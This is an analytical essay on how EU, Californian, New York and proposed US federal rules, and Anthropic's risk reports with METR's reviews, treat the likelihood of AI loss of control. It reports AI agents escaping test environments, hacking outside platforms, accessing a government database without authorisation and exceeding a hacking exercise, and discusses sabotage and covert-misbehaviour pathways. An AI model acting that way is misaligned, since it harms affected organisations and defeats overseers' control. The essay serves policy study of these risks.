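This is a forecast of capability and doesn't give the probability of harm, but it helps separate the chance that someone builds a dangerous system from the chance of disaster if they do. If two developers both rate loss of control "unlikely", their forecasts would show whether either expects to reach the next tier soon and is relying on its safeguards.

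Forecasts of this kind are also much easier to check than an estimate for Harm C. If a company predicted that it would reach a tier in 2029 and reached it in 2027, its forecast was off by two years. The safety margin must allow for how accurate similar assessments have been, so the AI Office could reasonably ask a company that has often reached tiers earlier than it predicted to widen its margin.

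A forecast can affect decisions more directly than an estimate of harm does. Measure 4.2 applies when a risk is unacceptable or when the developer can reasonably foresee that it soon will be. If reaching the next tier would make the risk unacceptable and the forecast puts that tier three months away, the developer must act before proceeding.

At the Taskforce's July meeting, the AI Office explained how companies can supplement pre-release tests by studying how people use a model and how it behaves after release, according to CADE. The Code requires companies to use their best efforts to collect this information for their forecasts. Usage data could show, for example, that customers are giving agents longer tasks with less supervision. It is less useful for spotting a model that behaves well until it has a rare opportunity to misbehave.

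### Three published frameworks

Collman and colleagues reviewed five safety frameworks. Three frameworks published after those five handled loss of control in different ways, and none of the three stated a probability for it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no category with that name. The closest was AI self-improvement, for which it set two capability levels. A model reached the lower level, "High", if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a skilled mid-career engineer would. The framework placed autonomous replication and undermining safeguards in a separate group of risks for further research.

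Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 addressed low-probability catastrophic failures more directly. It described levels of "instrumental reasoning", a model's ability to understand its own situation and act stealthily. A model reached the first level when the company could no longer rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Because this test is based on possibility, applying it strictly would trigger safeguards even if the danger were very improbable, which suits a rare catastrophe. But the company decides what it has ruled out, and two evaluators could disagree about the same results.

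xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 did contain a number. The company would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a set of questions that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The limit is measurable, as the Code requires of tiers. But it measures a propensity on one test, and the framework gave no way to convert a 49% rate of dishonesty into a chance of losing control.

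Companies revise these documents often. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its practices align with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A framework describes a general procedure, while the estimate for a particular model belongs in its Model Report. Some companies publish ratings separately, as Anthropic does in its risk reports.

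### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the Act. A regulation in force since 10 August governs how the Commission gains access to models, appoints independent experts and conducts proceedings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

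The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said in Dublin that the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). That question is highly relevant to loss of control, but it concerns safeguards, not the probability that they fail.

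The questions had become urgent because AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations in the summer. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin writes, citing Euronews. According to the European Commission, its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

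Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a strong legal defence. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

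The dispute could depend on whether the companies were testing in real-world conditions, which the exclusion does not cover. The agents did reach real organisations, but the companies can answer that they never meant the tests to leave a closed environment. It could also matter whether a model involved was already on the market, because the exclusion covers only the period before that. The Code supports the Commission's position, since its signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law on which the fines depend.

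Whether the exclusion covers tests before release matters more for loss of control than for most other risks. Criminals generally need access to a model before they can misuse it, so an assessment on the day of release can still prevent much of the harm. But an agent that escapes during a test can do damage before the model is on sale and before the developer owes the AI Office a Model Report. If the exclusion covers such tests, the Commission could enforce the duty to assess loss of control only after one of the most dangerous periods had passed.

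## Laws that define catastrophe by its size

California's law on advanced AI applies to models that a company uses only internally, including before release, when the EU may be unable to police them. The law defines severity by a number of casualties and a sum in dollars, whereas a developer that follows the EU Code can just call a harm "high". New York has adopted the same definition as California, but neither state gives a figure for likelihood.

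### Who the laws cover and what they require

California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

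SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to harm above a certain size in a single incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
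- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would, if a person did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of internal use, normally every three months. The law does not require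 the company to estimate a probability, even in a word such as "moderate", which the EU Code would allow.

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered only models that had cost more than $100 million to train (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

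New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's SB 53 in its enforcement.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
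| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Can the office add reporting duties? | No general power to do so | Yes |

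According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030. The enacted law omits this requirement. The auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but not how well the developers had judged the likelihood of a catastrophe.

### Federal attempts to override the states

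A December 2025 executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and makes some federal funding conditional on states' AI laws. State laws still remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, according to ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that two House members asked the Commerce Department in February 2026 to include the RAISE Act in its review of burdensome state laws.

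Members of Congress have since proposed several replacements. A House draft in June would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In July, two House Republicans proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for catastrophic-risk assessments and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. SB 53 provides that it gives way to any federal law that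 preempts it.

### How likely is "material"?

Neither state defines "foreseeable" or "material", or gives a period over which to measure the risk. Both also set a single threshold for severity, so they put an incident that kills 51 people in the same "catastrophic" category as one that kills everyone.

"Foreseeable" is as ambiguous here as it was in American environmental law, where it could refer to probability, evidence or causal distance. But a developer in California would struggle to argue that loss of control in general is unforeseeable, because the legislature's own findings list it among the possible catastrophic risks. New York's findings omit that list, although its definition still includes evading control. A dispute over Harm C would therefore probably be about whether the risk is "material".

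Suppose a court decided that a 1% annual chance of an incident that kills 51 people is material. The court could extend that decision in at least three ways to an incident that kills a million people.

| Rule | Material for 51 deaths | Material for one million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every catastrophe | 1% a year | 1% a year |
| Same expected number of deaths | 1% a year | About one in two million a year |
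| Same slope as the Dutch nuclear limit | 1% a year | About one in 38 billion a year |

The first rule gives absurd results. A developer could treat a 0.9% annual chance of a million deaths as immaterial, even though that amounts to 9,000 expected deaths a year. But a 1% annual chance of 51 deaths, which is about half an expected death a year, would be material. The probability threshold should therefore fall as the number of deaths rises.

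In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a case about undisclosed merger talks, the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material under American securities law depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A court need not apply that test to an AI safety law, but both legislatures wrote that they wanted developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which suggests that magnitude should matter there too.

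A threshold based on expected harm also makes the missing probability less of a problem. If a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion loss is material, so is a one in 100,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion loss. For the developer of the coding agent's model, with 10,000 independent business customers, the three guesses for the annual probability of Harm C were 0.001%, 1% and 63%. Even the lowest is one in 100,000, so the developer would have to treat Harm C as material without knowing which guess was right. Under the first rule, the developer could avoid the duty by choosing the lowest guess.

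Under such a threshold, someone could make any scenario count, even the spell-checker one, by inflating its severity. The word "foreseeable" can prevent this if courts read it as requiring credible evidence, as the 1986 environmental rule did. The evidence would then determine whether a scenario deserves attention at all, and "material" would require weighing its probability against its severity.

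The Dutch slope is too strict as a limit on what a company may do, but it is more reasonable as a trigger for disclosure, because a false alarm leads only to some analysis and a few paragraphs in a report. But a threshold of one in 38 billion would make almost every imaginable catastrophe "material", so the term would serve little purpose.

### Fast and slow losses of control

The requirement of a single incident is easy to apply when people lose control quickly. Suppose the coding agent escapes the firm's control one afternoon and locks the administrators out of a hospital network, and sixty patients die before staff restore the systems. More than 50 people have died, clearly in a single incident in which the agent evaded its user's control.

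Suppose that hundreds of companies hand their purchasing and lending to copies of one model over three years. The model hides what it is doing and steers decisions towards its own ends. It causes 500 separate losses of $40 million each, or $20 billion in total, but no single loss comes near $1 billion. The state could argue that the model's evasion of control was one incident with many effects, and the developer could answer that there were 500 incidents, each too small to count.

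The laws don't define "incident", and similar words have led to expensive disputes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center fought over whether two planes hitting two towers made one "occurrence" or two. Juries decided it was one for some insurers and two for others. Those attacks took place within a single morning, and counting incidents would be even harder if people lost control of an AI system for three years.

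Part of the slow case falls outside the law no matter how a court counts incidents. The law defines harm as deaths, serious injuries and property losses, so a permanent loss of the ability to correct an AI system could fall outside the definition if nobody had yet been hurt and no property had been lost. Irreversibility is much of what makes strict loss of control so severe, but it is not part of the definition. There is a good argument that an irreversible loss of control would create a material risk of mass death later, but it requires the kind of forecast that developers find hardest to make.

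The causal test is easier to satisfy. A model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm, so in the hospital case, the hospital's neglect of its security updates would not alone exempt the developer. The original New York bill was narrower because it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Read literally, that wording would have excluded nearly every rare catastrophe.

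In the slow case, thousands of human decisions come between the model and the losses. Managers choose to delegate, banks approve loans, and auditors miss warnings. Each of these makes it easier to argue that the model's contribution was minor, and New York's law expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

The list of causes leaves another gap. If a model controlling a power grid makes a mistake and 500 people die, it has not helped to build a weapon or evaded anyone's control. Whether its conduct would be a crime if a person had done it may depend on intent, a concept that courts have developed for people. Stix and colleagues call this type of accident a "pure malfunction" and count it as a possible trigger for loss of control.

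### Near misses

The incidents of summer 2026 show that a real escape can fall far below these thresholds. In July, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked an outside platform, and OpenAI did not find out until days later, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The lawsuit, which four non-profit groups brought against OpenAI and four other AI companies, also alleges that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

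The complaint alleges that the agents evaded control, but its account of the incidents mentions no deaths and no billion-dollar loss. Under the taxonomy by Stix and colleagues, the incidents look like deviations. The taxonomy's limit for a deviation is $1.4 billion, so a $1.2 billion loss would be large enough for the state's definition of a catastrophe but still count as a deviation.

Companies may not even have to report an escape of this kind under SB 53. A loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes through an existing security gap without deceiving the developer might not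 qualify. New York uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would not make such an escape reportable.

The narrow definition is a serious weakness because near misses are among the few data that could improve an estimate for Harm C. Aviation regulators learn from near collisions as well as actual ones. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised annual statistics on the incidents it reviews, but if companies report only incidents that meet the definition, the statistics will include few escapes that caused no harm.

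California can still act under other laws. In November 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). In Congress, a bipartisan bill that cites OpenAI's hack of the AI company Hugging Face would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The department could presumably act without showing that the harm was likely, because the test is whether a system is capable of causing it.

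### A federal bill that asks about likelihood

On the day California enacted SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that takes nearly the opposite approach. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy that would "systematically collect data on the likelihood of adverse AI incidents" for each advanced system. The bill lists loss of control first among these incidents.

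Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and the model on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would give each developer a report on the risks it found and send Congress a yearly plan for federal oversight, including an evaluation of existential risks.

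The bill would not require developers to estimate the probability of losing control. The government would do the testing, so developers would not be tempted to choose a low figure. But the department would only have to collect data on likelihood, which it could do without stating the probability of a catastrophe.

The bill's definition of loss of control also has no minimum size. It includes any scenario in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". If the coding agent broke a minor rule in 30 of 1,000 test tasks, the department could record a 3% likelihood of a "loss-of-control scenario" per task. Readers would learn almost nothing about Harm C from that figure. Stix and colleagues warn that unclear definitions can encourage people to raise false alarms about events that fall short of a real loss of control. The department could avoid this by reporting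 minor and severe cases separately, but the bill doesn't require that.

As of June 2026, the latest action on the bill was still its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*.

### Should the law give a probability?

Legislators had good reasons to describe likelihood in words instead of setting a numerical limit. If SB 53 had set the limit at one in a million a year, developers would have had to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and Jackson and colleagues found few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios. A company could have complied on paper with an estimate that looked rigorous but meant little. Courts and regulators can also interpret words more strictly as evidence accumulates, whereas only the legislature can change a number in a statute.

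The main drawback is that each developer sets its own probability threshold. Two developers could have equally dangerous models, each with a 0.1% annual chance of killing a million people. If the first treats anything below 1% as immaterial and the second uses a threshold of one in 100,000, only the second will report a catastrophic risk. Readers would conclude that the first model was safer, and the second developer's reputation would suffer because it chose the stricter threshold.

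Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage the worst abuses. But they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Without an agreed method or threshold, it is hard to prove that a statement like "we do not consider this risk material" was unreasonable. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, while the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its revenue.

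A developer can also violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. This gives legal force to the capability tiers in those frameworks, but it also makes a company that sets a precise limit much more likely to be penalized than one that promises "appropriate" measures. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of who is covered, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. Nobody is therefore required to review whether the word "material" in that definition is working.

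The legislature could keep the flexible wording and still make developers easier to compare by requiring each one to publish the annual probability at which it considers a risk material, both for an incident with 51 deaths and for one with a million. Developers could state these thresholds without knowing the actual chance of a disaster, because the thresholds would be policy choices. A company that gave the same probability for both would have to explain why. New York may not need a new law for this, because its office can add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency.

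## Company risk reports

Neither state requires a developer to publish an overall rating of how much catastrophic risk its models pose, but Anthropic does so voluntarily. For its risk reports, the company chooses a few catastrophes in advance, examines how its models could contribute to each, and rates the risk in words such as "very low". In August 2026 it raised its rating for the category closest to loss of control from "very low" to "low".

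### From a pilot to a regular report

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run that assessed the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that these models would act on their own in misaligned ways (ways their developer would reject) and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each reviewed the report. Anthropic let both read the passages it had withheld from the public and asked whether it was right to withhold them (Anthropic, 2025).

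*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, written by one of the pilot's authors, explains why the company chose the name "risk report". In other industries, the usual term "safety case" tends to imply rigorous methods and decades of statistics on failure rates. AI safety does not have these yet, so the company used a weaker term.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company's policy at the time required a detailed case about misalignment for any model that could. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, so it wrote the case anyway, as its *Sabotage Risk Report*. Later that month, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, and committed to publishing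 a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| Document | Rating for misalignment or sabotage |
|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| Report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| First regular risk report, February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| System card for Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | "Very low" |
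| Second regular risk report, August 2026 | "Low" |

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated three other dangers. It rated the risk from automated research as "very low", from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and from new types of these weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In the next paragraph, the company summarised all four risks as "low". It therefore used "low" both as a broad category that includes "very low" and as a rating above "very low".

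### What the ratings cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". California law sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and Anthropic addresses that law in separate documents. A model could therefore pose a low catastrophic risk under Anthropic's definition but a material one under California's.

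The February rating for sabotage concerned a model that tampers with the systems or decisions of a powerful organisation, for example by altering the results of safety research. People would have lost control of the model in the sense that it was acting against them unnoticed, but the disaster itself might come much later. Anthropic therefore measured the severity of sabotage by how much it would raise the chance of another catastrophe. It gave a proportional rise of 50% or more as an example of a very large increase, but the example doesn't specify the starting chance. A 50% rise would take a 2% chance of global catastrophe to 3%, and a 0.1% chance to 0.15%, so the increase would be 20 times as large in the first case.

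For each risk, the company also assesses how much danger its models add to what other developers have already created, and how much danger there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second assessment prevents a company from excusing its own contribution because its competitors are just as bad.

Anthropic's policy recommends that all leading developers make "a strong argument" that their systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. It does not set a maximum probability. Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard itself but doesn't guarantee that it will. It also concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment.

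### How Anthropic reached the August rating

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a more formal argument. It focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and on Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that the company uses only internally. The argument has four steps:

1. Define the risk as the catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour, not counting harm that safeguards prevent.
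2. Divide it into harm through eight listed pathways, harm through pathways not on the list, and harm from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately.
3. Divide the harm through listed pathways by type of misalignment.
4. Split each type into three factors and multiply them.

The listed pathways include undermining safety research, corrupting the training of later models, escaping to outside computers, and interfering with decisions in governments. In symbols, the calculation is

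R = R(listed) + R(unlisted) + R(engineered)

R(listed) = sum of P × H × U over the types of misalignment

Here *P* is the chance that a type of misalignment exists, *H* is the expected harm if it exists and nobody intervenes, and *U* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

There are three types of misalignment. Misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think it probably exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of situations, so that tests should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. The table restates the company's claims in terms of the three factors.

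| Type of misalignment | Chance it exists (P) | Harm if it exists (H) | Share not prevented (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low for P and H combined | Low for P and H combined | Low |

This improves on a one-word risk rating because a critic can accept that pervasive misalignment is improbable but doubt that anyone would stop it. Zvi Mowshowitz does this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim commentary. He argues that if such misalignment exists, the company has failed to detect it, and so has probably failed to contain it too.

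The factors also depend on one another. The company's first claim is that its models are unlikely to be able to misbehave covertly, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose that if the claim is true, *P* for pervasive misalignment is 0.1% and *U* is 20%, so their product is 0.02%. If the claim is false, *P* might be 5% and *U* 90%, for a product of 4.5%. With a 5% chance that the claim is false, the average product is about 0.24%, or 12 times what it would be if the claim were certainly true. The chance that an analysis is wrong creates the same problem, and here one mistake would raise two factors at once.

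Risks outside the list of pathways get less analysis. Anthropic argues that its list is sufficient because it has looked for other routes and found none that matter as much. Mowshowitz replies that the company prepared for these eight dangers, so its success against them is weak evidence of how it would handle a danger it did not expect. Unexpected dangers belong in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row.

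Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low". Mowshowitz points out that the overall rating therefore could not be better than "low", because the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic nevertheless held that its arguments probably still supported an overall rating of "very low", and chose "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain. The two positions are compatible only if "low" in the engineered category can also mean "very low", as it did in the February summary.

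### Multiplying words

Anthropic's policy page describes the risk reports as documents that "quantify risk". But Mowshowitz does not think a strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and calls the overall conclusion "kind of vibey". Without definitions, nobody can multiply "low" by "somewhat low". The product is 0.2% if the terms mean 1% and 20%, but 4% if they mean 10% and 40%.

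The differences add up across the whole calculation. Suppose two readers agree with every rating in the table but understand the words differently.

| Rating | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 90% |
| Somewhat low | 20% | 40% |
| Low | 1% | 10% |
| Very low | 0.1% | 2% |

For simplicity, let *H* be the chance per year that the misalignment would cause one catastrophe of a fixed size if nobody intervened. Both readers put the missing rating for the harm from pervasive misalignment at 50%.

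| Type of misalignment | First reader's annual risk | Second reader's annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| Unknown and pervasive | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 0.01% | 1% |
| Total | 0.029% | 2.3% |

The second total is about 80 times the first. The readers would also set different priorities, because known misalignment is the smallest of the three dangers for the first reader, but for the second it is more than twice as large as pervasive misalignment.

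Suppose the developer of the coding agent's model published these ratings, and the danger came equally from 10,000 business customers. From the same ratings, the first reader would estimate the coding firm's share of the risk at about one in 34 million a year, and the second at about one in 430,000. The firm's tipping point was one in five million, so only the second reader would rank Harm C above the data breach.

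### How people interpret probability words

Real people disagree as much as these two invented readers. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst who had worked on the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

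The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a chance below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" as a chance below 1%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probabilities the words conveyed. Their answers were generally closer to 50% than the definitions allowed, even when they could look up the definitions. The answers matched the definitions more closely when the sentence included the numerical range beside the word.

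Readers who make the same mistake with a risk report would overestimate the danger. But vague wording could also benefit a company, because readers who already trust the company can take "very low" to mean practically zero.

The climate panel's scale is too coarse for Harm C. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it would apply to all of the firm's guesses of one in 10,000, one in a million and one in a billion. A scale for catastrophes needs more terms below 1%, each covering perhaps a tenfold range.

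### What METR found

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it considered several of the supporting claims weak. A reader who compared only the ratings would miss this disagreement.

METR was more critical of the February section on automated research, which covers the risk that AI systems could speed up research, especially on AI itself, so much that governments and companies could not keep up. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to show what the model could not do, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its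 rating.

A survey of 16 employees is weak evidence. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and all had said the model could not replace an entry-level researcher, up to about 17% of the staff might have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would not solve the main problem, which is that employees were judging their own company's product. They may know the model better than anyone else, but they also share many assumptions and interests.

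By August, Anthropic had added a more concrete measure, CoBench, which tests how many of the company's past internal technical problems a model can diagnose correctly. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, while the company thought a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. This partly answers METR's objection, because a reviewer can check a score more easily than an employee's impression. However, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

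The second review of automated research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared in November. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

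Under the scaling policy, a model crosses that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate for reasons plausibly connected with automated research. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective resources behind AI normally grow ninefold in a year, they would grow 81-fold. Crossing the threshold would commit Anthropic to further measures, including outside review of its risk reports.

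METR and Anthropic could disagree usefully about the threshold because it includes a number. Each can say what growth rate it sees and how much of that it attributes to AI. Their agreement that the risk is "low" is harder to interpret, because METR might mean one in 50 and Anthropic one in 5,000.

METR's access has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review of the August rating for misalignment as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments. They expect different terms in future. The terms were already better for the November review, when Anthropic could redact only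 non-public information and METR could disclose that redactions had been made.

This kind of outside review is more than the EU Code requires for a probability estimate. But it is a weak version of the forum that Metcalf and colleagues describe, because METR cannot make Anthropic change a rating or withdraw a model.

### When something goes wrong

Mythos 5 was still rated "very low" for alignment risk when Anthropic published the model's system card, a document about its abilities and safety. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model on a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the exercise that affected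 real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, among transcripts the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

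Anthropic raised its rating in the August risk report. By then it had disclosed the three cases it found in July, and the institute had reported its own test, but the January case was not yet public. In a later system card, the company says it now considers the risk from misalignment "low rather than very low" because recent disclosures of incidents had increased its uncertainty. Nobody outside the company can tell how large that change was. The estimated risk could have gone from 0.9% to 1.1%, or from one in a million to one in 100.

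How much the rating should have changed depends partly on what the company had already concluded from seeing no problems. In its February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reasoned that if its earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals, it would probably have seen warning signs. Seeing none makes a dangerous model about 20 times less likely if a company would notice 95% of such models, but only about half as likely if it would notice half of them.

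The incidents suggest that companies should be careful with this inference. The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so it had already happened when Anthropic published its report on that model, but the company did not discover it for about seven months. Another case, from April, went undetected for roughly three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter to the company from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar. The office complains that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. However, these were records of tests, which the company may have watched less closely than ordinary use, and the wider search is fairly good evidence that it has not missed many similar cases.

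The other consideration is how likely the incidents would be if the models were not dangerous. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of having dangerous aims, and a model with such aims would cause an incident like these 80% of the time. If an overeager but otherwise harmless model would cause one 40% of the time, an incident raises the chance of dangerous aims to about 0.2%. If a harmless model would cause one only 4% of the time, the chance rises to about 2%.

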